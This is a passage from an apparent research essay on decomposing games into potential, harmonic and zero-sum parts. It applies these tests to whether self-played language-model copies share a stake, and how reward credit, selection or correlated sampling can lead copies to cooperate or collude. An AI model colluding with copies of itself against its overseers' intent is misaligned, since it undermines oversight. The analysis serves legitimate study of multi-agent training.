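The tripled pennies have a potential component only because the two players' payoffs are on different scales. In that component, both players get −1 if the coins match and 1 if they differ, as though they had a common interest in showing different sides. Ordinary matching pennies has no such component. If we multiply the column player's payoffs by k, the potential share of the squared payoffs is

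(k − 1)² / (2(1 + k²))

This is 10% for k = 2 and 20% for k = 3, and it approaches 50% as k grows.

The limit of one half reflects how the decomposition treats one-sided interests. In a road-sharing example that Candogan and colleagues use, one driver loses 2 for every other driver on the same road, while the others don't care where that driver goes. Yet in the potential component the others gain by avoiding that driver, and in the harmonic component they gain the same amount by sharing the road with that driver. These gains cancel in the full game, but someone who looked at only one component would wrongly conclude that the others care where that driver goes.

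The number of actions matters as well. The balance at each outcome includes a term for every available change of action, so a player with more actions contributes more terms. In a two-player harmonic game whose payoffs average zero over each player's own actions, the row player's payoffs times the number of rows and the column player's times the number of columns must add up to zero. This game is harmonic, for example:

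| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **Bottom** | −3, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −2 |

The game is strategically zero-sum with g = 3/2, although its payoffs don't add up to zero. Changing every 2 to a 3 would make it zero-sum but give it a potential component. Games like this also have many equilibria. In equilibrium, the row player must choose each row half the time, but the column player can choose Middle with any probability, as long as Left and Right are equally likely.

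Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2019), in *Decomposition of games*, draw attention to a stranger case. Give the row player in matching pennies a second copy of Tails, identical to the first in its effect on both players. Nothing of substance has changed, yet the decomposition now has all three components. The potential component is:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 4/15, 3/5 | −4/15, −3/5 |
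| **Tails** | −2/15, 1/5 | 2/15, −1/5 |
| **Tails (copy)** | −2/15, 1/5 | 2/15, −1/5 |

The method takes averages as if the row player chose each action equally often. With two copies of Tails, the row player would then show Tails two thirds of the time, which makes Heads look like a good choice for the column player, who wins when the coins differ. The potential component accounts for 8% of this game in the norm that Candogan and colleagues use, which multiplies each player's squared payoffs by that player's number of actions.

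Matching pennies remains strategically zero-sum if we rescale a payoff or duplicate an action, and no coarse plan improves on the equilibria of the resulting games. A potential component is therefore evidence that coordination would help the players only if we have some reason to trust the payoff units and the list of actions. For a model trained on text, many different replies amount to the same move, so the list of actions depends largely on how someone chose to describe the game.

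### Weighted versions

Abdou and colleagues fix these problems with two sets of weights. The first set applies to each player's own actions. When we duplicate an action, the original and its copy share the original's weight. In the pennies example, Heads has a weight of 1 and each copy of Tails has 1/2, so the potential component vanishes again. The second set applies to the opponents' actions and adjusts for differences in scale. For the tripled pennies, a weight of 1/3 on all the column player's gains removes the potential component.

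They prove that if the weights change along with the game in this way, transforming a game and then decomposing it gives the same result as decomposing it and then transforming the components. An earlier weighted version by Cheng and colleagues gave each player a single weight. This handles a change of units but not duplicated actions, because uniform play is still an equilibrium of every harmonic game in that version.

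The drawback of weights is that somebody has to choose them. Abdou and colleagues show that two choices lead to the same decomposition only if they are proportional. Exact duplicates are easy to recognise and weight correctly, but near-duplicates require judgement. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026), for instance, still uses the original decomposition, with equal weights, to study how large a share of the payoffs in a family of games can be potential.

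*No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) calls a game harmonic if there is any way to give every action a positive weight so that, at every outcome, the weighted gains from all single-player changes of action add up to zero. The definition doesn't need weights on the opponents' actions, because these can be absorbed into the payoffs. Absorbing them doesn't change how any player ranks their own actions against a given choice of pure actions by the others, but it can change the mixed equilibria.

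Their example is a siege. An army decides whether to attack a fortress, and the fortress decides whether to prepare its defences:

| | Defend | Don't defend |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | −3, 1 | 2, −4 |
| **Don't attack** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game is harmonic in the weighted sense if the army's actions have weights of 1 and 5 and the fortress's have weights of 2 and 3. If the army attacks a defended fortress, it would gain 3 by not attacking, or 15 when multiplied by the weight of 5. The fortress would lose 5 by dropping its defences, or 15 when multiplied by the weight of 3. The weighted gain and loss cancel, and the other three outcomes also balance. With equal weights, the potential component would make up 22% of the sum of squares left after removing the nonstrategic part.

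Legacci and colleagues show that dividing each player's weights by their total always gives probabilities that form an equilibrium of a harmonic game. Here the army attacks with probability 1/6 and the fortress defends with probability 2/5. However, a game can have a completely mixed equilibrium without being harmonic, as some coordination games do.

For two players with total weights m₁ and m₂, the balance condition in the weighted definition requires m₁A + m₂B to be a row term plus a column term. This is Moulin and Vial's test with g = m₂/m₁. In the siege, the totals are 6 and 5, and the values of d are −5 and 6, so both methods give g = 5/6. Legacci and colleagues also prove that every two-player zero-sum game with a completely mixed equilibrium is harmonic, using the equilibrium probabilities as weights. Rescaling and adding nonstrategic terms extends this result to strategically zero-sum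 games. The two-player games that are harmonic for some choice of weights are therefore exactly the strategically zero-sum games with a completely mixed equilibrium. The generalised rock-paper-scissors game is one of them, even though it has a potential component in the original decomposition.

This wider class does not have a decomposition of its own, so we still have to fix the weights before dividing a game into components. For fixed weights, the sum of two harmonic games is harmonic, but this can fail when the two games need different weights. In the tripled pennies, the column player wins 3 if the coins differ and loses 3 if they match, while the row player wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose we add a second game that swaps the two players' payoffs. Each game is harmonic for some weights, but in their sum both players get 2 if the coins differ and −2 if they match,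 which is a pure common-interest game.

Harmonic games are also distinct from zero-sum games, even when weights are allowed. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, treat the two as different versions of opposed interests. For example, in the donation game with its surplus removed, donating moves one point from the donor to the recipient. This game is zero-sum, but it is a potential game and no positive weights make it harmonic. Conversely, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) describes harmonic games with several players whose payoffs don't add up to a constant. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) notes that the weights enter the balance condition linearly, so checking whether suitable weights exist means solving linear equations. It applies this check to a game with directly opposed preferences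 and finds that no weights work.

Researchers who study learning prefer to contrast potential games with harmonic games rather than zero-sum ones, mainly because common learning methods behave in opposite ways in potential and harmonic games. The weights make that classification more robust, but they don't affect what the decomposition leaves out. In the donation game, the benefit b stays in the nonstrategic component whatever weights we choose.

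## Can a game be competitive and common-interest at once?

Nonstrategic terms don't affect incentives, so we can swap the ones in the donation game for others. With b = 3 and c = 1, subtracting 2 from a player's payoff whenever the other donates makes the game zero-sum. Subtracting 4 instead gives both players the same payoff in every cell:

| Outcome | Original | Subtract 2 | Subtract 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
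| Both donate | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Only the row player donates | −1, 3 | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Only the column player donates | 3, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Neither donates | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In all three games, each player gains exactly 1 by keeping, so the donation game has the same incentives as both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game.

Sung-Ha Hwang and Luc Rey-Bellet study such cases in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*. They call two games strategically equivalent if they differ only in nonstrategic terms. Moulin and Vial's definition is broader because it also allows rescaling. A game is zero-sum equivalent if it is strategically equivalent, in Hwang and Rey-Bellet's sense, to a zero-sum game. It is a potential game exactly when it is strategically equivalent to a common-interest game, whose shared payoff serves as the potential function. The donation game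 belongs to both classes.

A two-player game is zero-sum equivalent if the interaction parts of A and B are negatives of each other, and it is a potential game if they are equal. It can be both only if the interaction parts are zero. Each player's payoff is then a term for their own action plus a term for the other player's, so neither player's incentives depend on what the other does. Each player has a strictly dominant action unless two of their actions tie for best.

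### Splitting a game into three pieces

Most games belong to neither class, but Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that every game can be split into parts that do. They call a game normalised if each player's payoffs average zero over that player's own actions, whatever the other players do. Their first theorem is that every game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a normalised common-interest game and a zero-sum equivalent game. Their second is that the zero-sum equivalent part can be split further, into a normalised zero-sum game and a game that belongs to both classes.

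In a two-player game with interaction parts Ā and B̄, the normalised common-interest piece gives both players (Ā + B̄)/2. The normalised zero-sum piece gives the row player (Ā − B̄)/2 and the column player the negative of that. The rest of the game, which consists of the row and column averages, goes into the overlap piece.

Their example has three actions per player:

| | First | Second | Third |
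|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 4, 4 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Second** | 1, −1 | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| **Third** | −1, 1 | 0, −2 | 2, 2 |

Four simple rules generate the whole table. The last two columns below show how they add up in two of the cells:

| Piece | Rule | First, First | First, Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-interest | both get 2 for matching, −1 otherwise | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| Zero-sum | ordinary rock-paper-scissors | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
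| Own action | a player gets 1 for choosing First | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Nonstrategic | a player gets 1 if the other chooses First | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Total | | 4, 4 | −1, 1 |

The own-action and nonstrategic rules together make up the overlap piece.

On its own, the common-interest piece has an equilibrium wherever both players choose the same action, the zero-sum piece has uniform play as its only equilibrium, and the own-action piece makes First dominant. The full game has seven equilibria in which both players use the same strategy, the most that a non-degenerate symmetric game with three actions can have. If the own-action piece's bonus for choosing First rises above 4, First becomes dominant in the full game. If instead the rock-paper-scissors stake in the zero-sum piece rises above 4, the full game has no pure equilibrium.

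When the players have the same number of actions, the normalised zero-sum piece is the harmonic component from the previous section. *Decompositions of two player games* (2011), a forerunner of this work, shows that this component always consists of matching-pennies games, or of rock-paper-scissors games if the original game is symmetric. The newer work also splits the potential component into a common-interest piece and an own-action piece. In the donation game, the potential component is entirely a preference for one's own action. In rock-paper-scissors with a draw bonus of e, it is entirely common-interest, giving both players 2e/3 for a draw and −e/3 otherwise. This common-interest piece lets the players gain from a coarse plan to draw every round.

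### Prisoner's dilemmas inside and outside the overlap

Write R for each player's payoff when both cooperate and P for when both defect, with T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. Every symmetric 2×2 game is a potential game, so a prisoner's dilemma is in the overlap exactly when it is zero-sum equivalent. This requires d = R − S − T + P to be zero, or

R + P = S + T

The prisoner's dilemma is in the overlap class only if defecting brings the same gain whether the other player cooperates or defects. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* lists the game as an example of the class without mentioning this condition, but the condition follows from a test for symmetric games in the paper's 2018 working version.

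The dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not in the overlap, since 3 + 1 does not equal 5 + 0. Of the two dilemmas in Maggian and Spinola's experiment, the one that paid 20 for mutual cooperation is in the overlap, because 20 + 10 = 30 + 0, but the one that paid 29 is not.

Whether a game is in the overlap doesn't depend on how much the players could gain by cooperating. A donation game with b = 100 and c = 1 is in the overlap, and mutual donation gives each player 99 more than mutual keeping. The common-interest part doesn't measure this gain either. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that part gives both players −1/4 when they choose the same action and 1/4 when they choose different ones, even though in the full game both get 2 more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

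### What the ban on rescaling costs and buys

Matching pennies is still strategically zero-sum when the column player's payoffs are tripled. But it is no longer zero-sum equivalent, because the two players' values of d, 4 and −12, don't cancel without rescaling. The game's potential component comes only from this difference in scale, and it becomes a common-interest piece.

In return, the sum of two zero-sum equivalent games is always zero-sum equivalent, which is why a game can have a well-defined zero-sum equivalent part. Moulin and Vial's class lacks this property, as we saw when we added the tripled pennies to their swapped version. The two classes are the same among symmetric games, where rescaling never changes the result of the test.

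### Why there is usually one equilibrium

A two-player zero-sum equivalent game has a convex set of equilibria, like every game in Moulin and Vial's class. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove this with a method that also works for some larger games. For any joint strategy, they use the payoffs of the equivalent zero-sum game to add up what each player would get by switching alone to a best response. The players' current payoffs sum to zero, so this total equals the sum of their possible gains from switching. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the joint strategy is an equilibrium.

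With two players, each best-response payoff is the largest of several linear functions of the opponent's probabilities, so the total is a convex function. The equilibria are its lowest points, which form a convex set, so a game with two equilibria has infinitely many. This happens only in degenerate cases. All other two-player zero-sum equivalent games have exactly one equilibrium.

The method extends to games with more players, such as contests. Suppose several players spend money to win a prize, and each player's chance of winning is their share of the total spending. The chances always add up to 1, so the prize alone makes a constant-sum game. What a player spends depends only on that player's choice, so we can divide the same amount among the other players as a nonstrategic bonus, and the payoffs again have a constant sum. Hwang and Rey-Bellet use this version to prove that the contest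 has exactly one equilibrium when costs are proportional to spending. Earlier proofs relied on the fact that a player's payoff depends only on their own spending and the other players' total spending.

With two players and a prize of 100, each spends 25 in the unique equilibrium and ends up with 25 on average, so together they waste half the prize. If each spent only 1, each would average 49.

### How a third player weakens the notion

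Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games*, give a test for games in which players choose numbers, such as prices or quantities, and payoffs vary smoothly. Write u_i for player i's payoff and s_i for player i's choice. A game with n players is zero-sum equivalent if and only if

Σ_i ∂ⁿu_i / (∂s_1 ∂s_2 … ∂s_n) = 0

With two players, this mixed derivative corresponds to d in a 2×2 table. With more players, any term that leaves out a player's choice disappears when we differentiate, so the test does not detect interactions among only some of the players. The corresponding test for potential games does check every pair of players.

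For example, suppose players 1 and 2 are drivers who each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. Player 3 is in effect a dummy player, who takes no part in this and gets 0. If we subtract 2 from player 3's payoff whenever the drivers match, the three payoffs add up to zero. Player 3 can't affect this subtraction, so the change is nonstrategic. The game is therefore zero-sum equivalent even though two of its players have identical interests.

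The result about convex sets of equilibria fails in this game too. It is an equilibrium for both drivers to always keep left, or for both to always keep right, but not for both to keep left 90% of the time.

The condition becomes less restrictive as the number of players grows. If every player has two actions, it is a single equation: the players' total payoff, summed over all outcomes in which an even number of players choose their first action, must equal the same sum over all other outcomes. With ten players, the game has 10,240 payoffs, and this equation is the only constraint on them. If the payoffs are independent random draws centred on zero, the part of the game outside the zero-sum equivalent class accounts for 1/8 of the expected sum of squared payoffs with two players and 1/10,240 with ten.

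### Three firms and two types

The main example in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* is Cournot competition, in which firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make. With three firms, the price is α − β(s_1 + s_2 + s_3), where s_i is firm i's output. The price can fall below zero, so this formula always applies. Firm 1's profit then consists of terms that depend only on s_1, plus −βs_1s_2 and −βs_1s_3.

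The terms that depend only on a firm's own output belong to the overlap. The term −βs_1s_2 appears in the profits of firms 1 and 2. Firm 3 can't affect s_1 or s_2, so adding a term in s_1s_2 to its profit doesn't change its incentives. If we add −βs_1s_2, all three firms share the same term, which gives a common-interest game. If we add 2βs_1s_2 instead, the three terms sum to zero. The same argument works for the other two pairs, so the whole game is both a potential game and zero-sum equivalent.

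With only two firms, there is no third firm to offset the shared term, so the mixed derivatives add up to −2β and the game is not zero-sum equivalent. Adding a third firm changes the classification, but it does not make the first two more opposed to each other.

The label also doesn't rule out a joint gain. If α = 100, β = 1 and production costs nothing, each of the three firms makes 25 units in equilibrium and earns 625. Each would earn about 833 if they formed a cartel and made 50 units in total. The simple description of the overlap holds only for two players. This game is in the overlap but has no dominant action, because a firm's best output is half of what remains after subtracting the others' output from 100.

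The 2018 version extends the result to Bayesian games, in which players have private information. One player might not know whether the other's interests match or oppose their own. A standard way to analyse such a game is to treat each possible type of a player as a separate player. Two types of the same player never play each other, so every payoff term involves one type of each player and no others. Hwang and Rey-Bellet conclude that every two-player Bayesian game with finitely many types becomes zero-sum equivalent when expanded this way, provided at least one player has two or more types. Otherwise the expanded game is just the original one.

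The private information doesn't have to affect the payoffs. Suppose one of the two drivers had either tea or coffee at breakfast, and the other doesn't know which. Treating the tea drinker and the coffee drinker as separate players gives a three-player game. We can subtract from each one's payoff an amount that depends only on what the other two players do, so the game is zero-sum equivalent even though the drivers' interests are still identical.

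### Networks of two-player games

Requiring payoffs to add up to zero also does little to help find equilibria once there are three players. *On minmax theorems for multiplayer games* points out that finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding one in a general two-player game. Researchers have therefore looked for a stronger condition.

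*Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues, 2016) describes games on a network in which each player is a node and each linked pair plays a two-player game. A player chooses one action, uses it in all of their games, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The overall game is a network zero-sum game if the players' payoffs add up to zero at every outcome.

This rules out the charge on player 3 in the driving example. In a network game, player 3's payoff is the sum of a term involving player 1 and a term involving player 2, and such a sum cannot depend on whether players 1 and 2 match.

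Cai and colleagues prove that every network zero-sum game gives all players exactly the same payoffs as some network game in which each pair's payoffs have a constant sum. Individual pairs therefore have no shared interests, even though the definition restricts only the total payoff over the whole network.

In one example, evaders try to slip past inspectors. Suppose there are one evader, two inspectors and four exits, and each inspector is assigned two exits but can watch only one of them. The evader gets 1 for escaping. Otherwise, the inspector who catches the evader gets 1. The three players' payoffs always sum to 1, but the payoffs in the game between the evader and the first inspector sum to 1 if the evader heads for one of that inspector's exits, and to 0 otherwise. We can make this sum constant by subtracting 1 from the evader's payoff in that game whenever the evader heads for one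 of the first inspector's exits, and adding it back in the game with the second inspector. Each player's overall payoff stays the same, and the payoffs now always sum to 0 in the first game and 1 in the second.

The general proof works the same way. If everyone's actions are fixed except those of two linked players, the payoffs from every other link depend on at most one of the two actions. Since the overall total is constant, the two players' total payoff from their own link must be a term for one player's action plus a term for the other's. Shifting these terms between each player's own links makes every pair constant-sum. The three Cournot firms fail this condition because the total for firms 1 and 2 contains −2βs_1s_2, which cannot be written as such a sum.

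Network zero-sum games keep some properties of two-player zero-sum games. Linear programming still finds an equilibrium, and the players' marginal strategies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. For these reasons, *Beyond Strict Competition* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) starts from network zero-sum games to study how learners behave in games that are nearly competitive.

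But equilibria can now have different payoffs. Suppose player b plays matching pennies against a and against c, winning against a if the coins differ and against c if they match. If a can only show Heads and c chooses Heads, b breaks even whichever side it shows. In one equilibrium, b shows Tails, so a loses 1 and c gains 1. In another, b tosses the coin, and everyone gets 0 on average. Player b can therefore shift payoff from a to c without changing its own. Cai and colleagues leave open which games become network zero-sum after rescaling and adding nonstrategic terms, as in Moulin and Vial's definition.

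Even pairwise constant-sum games can have mostly "potential" incentives. In *Priority Coordination Games*, eight vehicles at a junction each announce a priority level, and the higher level goes first. The paths cross in 16 places, and at each crossing exactly one vehicle waits for the other. If each vehicle's payoff is minus the number of vehicles it waits for, the two payoffs from each crossing always sum to −1. Yet the potential component accounts for four fifths of the incentives, because announcing a higher level never makes a vehicle wait for more vehicles and often makes it wait for fewer. The vehicles have no shared interest in announcing higher levels, since there are 16 waits whatever levels they choose.

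## Which test shows whether copies have a shared stake?

Whether two copies of a model could gain together depends on who chooses and what they can change. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, if only one copy switches from keeping to donating, it loses 1. If both switch, each gains 2. An engineer who picks one policy for both copies gets 2 per copy if the policy always donates and 0 if it always keeps.

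Each of these situations needs a different test. The copies have nothing to gain together if:

| What changes | Condition, for some g > 0 where g appears | Class of game |
|---|---|---|
| One copy's behaviour, while the other's stays fixed | A + gB is a row term plus a column term | Strategically zero-sum |
| Both copies' behaviour, with each in its own seat | A + gB is constant | Strictly competitive |
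| One policy that fills both seats | A + B is constant | Constant-sum |

Each condition is stricter than the one above it, so a constant-sum game meets all three. Strictly speaking, two copies have a shared stake when A + B is not constant, because their total reward then depends on how they play together.

### One copy changes

A copy's gain from changing its action alone is the difference between two of its own payoffs. Nonstrategic terms, which depend only on the other copy's action, cancel out of that difference, so the right test ignores them, as strategic equivalence does. In a game that passes the test, each copy has the incentives of an opponent, and no plan that both would accept out of self-interest improves on their best equilibrium.

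Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fails, even though a copy that changes its move alone can gain only by defecting, which hurts the other copy. The game fails because the gain from defecting depends on what the other copy does, not because the copies have any reason to help each other.

### Both copies change, and each keeps its seat

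Now suppose the copies can agree on any joint plan and use a shared random signal to carry it out, but can't pay each other. Each cell of the payoff table can be drawn as a point, with the row player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the column player's on the vertical axis. By randomising over cells, the copies can reach every point in the smallest convex shape that contains these points.

If the shape has any area, the copies can start from a point inside it and move up and to the right, which helps both. If it has no area, it is a line segment or a single point. On a segment that slopes upwards, both copies can gain, and on a horizontal or vertical one, one copy can gain without the other losing. No such improvement is possible only when the shape is a segment that slopes downwards or a single point. In those two cases, the payoffs x and y satisfy x + gy = constant for some positive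 g, so A + gB is constant. Adler and colleagues' theorem gives the same condition for players who randomise independently.

The donation game's four payoff pairs, (2, 2), (−1, 3), (3, −1) and (0, 0), enclose an area when plotted. Matching pennies with the column player's payoffs tripled has only two payoff pairs, (1, −3) and (−1, 3). The line segment between them slopes downwards, so copies playing this game in fixed seats can't both gain.

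The test covers every starting point, including those no sensible player would choose. For example, matching pennies with the Quit action fails because both copies do better if nobody quits.

### One policy fills both seats

When the copies swap seats equally often, each one's average reward is half the total. This fixes the exchange rate g at 1, and the tripled pennies game then fails the zero-sum test. If the copies always show different sides, each averages (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, compared with 0 in equilibrium, because rotation divides the gain between them as a side payment would.

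The policy can get this gain only if its input identifies its seat. A policy that shows Heads with probability p in both seats produces matching coins with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half, so its average reward is never above 0. In the self-play method of Liu and colleagues, the system prompt identifies the seat, so a policy could show Heads in one seat and Tails in the other.

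A policy that knows its seat can use p as the row player and q as the column player. The total reward is then p'(A + B)q. Since the policy can pick out any single cell, this total is the same for every policy only if all entries of A + B are equal.

Symmetric games allow a sharper result. In such a game B_ij = A_ji, and if both copies follow the same policy p, each earns p'Ap on average. Suppose the game is also strategically zero-sum. The weight g = 1 then works, so A_ij + A_ji is a row term plus a column term. Exchanging i and j leaves the left side unchanged, so we can use the same list t for both terms:

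A_ij + A_ji = t_i + t_j

Setting j = i shows that t_i = A_ii, the payoff to each copy when both choose action i. Now average both sides over the two copies' choices. The left side becomes 2p'Ap and the right side becomes twice the average of the A_ii, so

p'Ap = Σ p_i A_ii

The reward from a common policy is thus a linear function of p. It is constant only if every A_ii equals the same number k, in which case A_ij + A_ji = 2k in every cell and the game is constant-sum. A symmetric game can therefore be strategically zero-sum even though copies can gain by changing their common policy. They can gain at most the difference between the largest and smallest A_ii.

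In the donation game, these payoffs are 2 for mutual donation and 0 for mutual keeping, so a policy that donates with probability p should earn 2p. To check this directly, note that both copies donate with probability p² and get 2 each. Each one-sided outcome has probability p(1 − p), and a copy gets −1 in one and 3 in the other. The average is therefore also 2p² + 2p(1 − p) = 2p.

The equation for A_ij + A_ji implies that if we subtract A_jj from every entry in column j of A, and make the matching change to B, the game becomes zero-sum and both copies get 0 whenever they choose the same action. The reward that a common policy earns therefore comes entirely from nonstrategic terms, which the strategic test discards.

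Conversely, if a symmetric game is not strategically zero-sum, the reward from a common policy is curved. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a policy that cooperates with probability p earns 1 + 3p − p² against its copy. In rock-paper-scissors with a draw bonus of e, a common policy earns e times the sum of its squared probabilities, which is e/3 for uniform play and e for always playing Rock. Two copies can therefore draw every round without a mediator by always playing Rock.

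In symmetric games, strict competition and a constant sum are the same condition, because g = 1 is the only weight that can make the variation in A and B cancel.

### What per-seat training responds to

Most self-play training of language models uses a policy gradient. The model samples an action, and the update changes the weights to make that action more likely, in proportion to the reward. Write π(i) for the probability of action i and ∇ log π(i) for the direction in which a change of weights raises the log of that probability fastest. If the row seat gets reward R, its average update is

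E[R ∇ log π(i)]

Suppose R includes a nonstrategic term c_j, which depends only on the other copy's action. If the two copies choose independently, given what each of them observes, then the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[c_j ∇ log π(i)] = E[c_j] × E[∇ log π(i)]

The last factor is Σ π(i) ∇ log π(i), which equals Σ ∇π(i). This sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The nonstrategic term therefore contributes nothing to the average update, however large it is.

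For example, take a copy that donates with probability 0.6 and has a single weight, for which ∇ log π is 0.4 for donating and −0.6 for keeping. If the other copy donates, this copy gets an extra 3 whatever it does. On average, the extra reward pushes it towards donating by 0.6 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.72 and towards keeping by 0.4 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.72. These pushes cancel, so only what the copy gives up by donating affects training, which reduces the probability of donating.

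Engineers use the same fact to make training less noisy. They subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward, from the reward and call the result the advantage. *GameSmith* allows any baseline that doesn't depend on the seat's own actions in that episode, because subtracting such a baseline doesn't change the average update.

When a whole team receives one reward, it is hard to tell what each member contributed. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) describes and builds on difference rewards, which subtract from the team's reward what the team would have earned if one member had taken some default action. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on what that member did, so any action of theirs that raises the difference also raises the team's reward. Foerster and colleagues replace the default action with an average over the member's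 possible actions. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same principle to language models that work together for a shared reward.

### How self-play systems credit the seats

The argument applies only if each seat's update uses that seat's own reward. Recent self-play systems for language models work this way. Liu and colleagues credit each turn only with the reward of the seat that took it, so adding the two seats' updates isn't the same as pooling their rewards. *GameSmith* treats each seat in turn as the learner and the other copy as part of the environment. Its objective must be defined per seat because the average reward over both seats of a zero-sum game is always zero, which would give the model nothing to learn from.

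Systems with unequal roles also assign credit separately to each role. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model poses queries as a Challenger and answers them as a Solver. The Solver gets credit for beating its average score on a query, and the Challenger gets credit for queries on which that average is low. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) uses rewards that are not zero-sum, but it too computes a separate advantage for each role before jointly updating the shared weights.

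*MARSHAL* (2025) normalises advantages separately for each role, because some roles have higher expected rewards than others. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) warns that one baseline for both roles would bias the updates. But by the argument above, a shared baseline that doesn't depend on the seat's actions adds noise to the updates, not bias.

Dividing by a standard deviation has a larger effect. *Dr. MAS* (2026) found that training was unstable when all agents shared one mean and one standard deviation, and most stable when each agent had its own. With separate standard deviations, tripling the column player's payoffs in matching pennies does not affect training, so Moulin and Vial's test, which allows rescaling, suits such a system well.

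But nonstrategic terms then affect the size of the updates, though not their average direction. For example, the row player in matching pennies might get a bonus of 10 whenever the column player shows Heads. Under uniform play, the row player's rewards would have a standard deviation of about 5.1, compared with 1 for the column player's. Normalisation would therefore give the row player's incentives only about a fifth as much weight as the column player's.

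The most direct evidence about language models comes from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several open models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, and credited each player with its own reward. The models tended to cooperate at first, but in all three games their average rewards fell to the level of greedy play. Ordinary training did not produce the cooperative outcome even though players could respond to earlier rounds, which they cannot do in a single donation game.

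### Pooling the rewards

Piche and colleagues also define a variant in which every player receives the sum of all players' rewards. The update then includes an action's effect on the other copy. In the donation game, donating changes the summed reward by 3 − 1 = 2, so training favours donating.

Changing the nonstrategic terms shows how much depends on the method of credit. The table gives the effect of donating instead of keeping on the reward that a seat is credited with:

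| Version of the donation game | Own reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 2 |
| Subtract 2 when the other copy donates | −1 | 0 |
| Subtract 4 when the other copy donates | −1 | −2 |

With per-seat credit, the average updates are the same in all three versions, and the copies learn to keep. With pooled rewards, they learn to donate in the original game, have no reason to change in the zero-sum version, and learn to keep in the third.

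Some methods pool rewards only under certain conditions. Piche and colleagues adapt Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to a player's usual update. The term multiplies the opponent's current advantage by a discounted sum of the player's own past advantages. The player therefore learns to favour actions that help the opponent when it has been doing well, and actions that hurt the opponent when it has been doing badly. Models trained this way earned more together than models trained only on their own rewards, and greedy opponents could not easily exploit them.

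### Selecting whole policies

An engineer can also keep only the policies with the highest average scores. If each candidate plays against itself, policies that donate more get higher scores, because each policy's score includes the benefit it receives from its copy.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests a closely related case. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Its reward is 1 higher if it cooperated in the previous round and 0.5 lower if it cooperates now. The researchers wanted it to maximize only its current reward, which would mean always defecting. When trained with a plain policy gradient, it almost always defected.

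They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner still updated only on the current reward. More frequent selection also made cooperation more likely.

When Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next, and cooperation fell to nearly its original level. Cooperation that arises in self-play should also fall if candidates play one another instead of themselves, because a donor's benefit then goes to a rival and selection no longer favours donating.

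A language model can also do the selecting. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had models write a single program for ten agents to run, then revise it after seeing the average reward per agent. In one game, Cleanup, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to help clean a river, which lets apples grow for everyone. Three rounds of revision raised the agents' total reward per step from 0.45 to 1.79 for programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and from −1.01 to 1.14 for those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The programs gave some agents the job of cleaning, although a selfish agent would leave that job to others.

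The prompt specified that all agents would run the same code and that the goal was to maximise reward per agent, so each model was choosing for the whole group. The programs the models wrote still missed some of the available gains. In an apple-collecting game, programs written with only reward per agent as feedback made agents waste actions on fighting. Adding measures such as equality and sustainability to the feedback raised Gemini's result in Cleanup to 2.75.

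### Correlated actions and memory

The policy-gradient argument also fails if the copies' actions are correlated in a way that their observations don't explain. Suppose each copy donates with probability p, and the correlation between their choices is r. A copy that donates is then more likely than usual to be receiving a donation. The average push towards donating is proportional to

p(1 − p)(rb − c)

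Training on each seat's own reward therefore favours donating when rb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the correlation r must exceed 1/3. Hamilton's rule in biology has the same form, with r as the relatedness of two animals.

Correlation could arise, for example, if the software used the same random numbers to sample both copies' replies. A signal in both copies' prompts would not have this effect, because the update takes the prompt into account, and for any given prompt the copies still choose independently.

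Other learning methods can create such a correlation by themselves. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings. In Krueger and colleagues' game, an agent usually repeats its last action, so most of its experience of cooperating comes from rounds that follow cooperation, when rewards are higher. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes a similar effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where two Q-learning algorithms choose the same action too often and end up cooperating most of the time. This doesn't happen if the algorithms update their estimates for all actions at the same speed.

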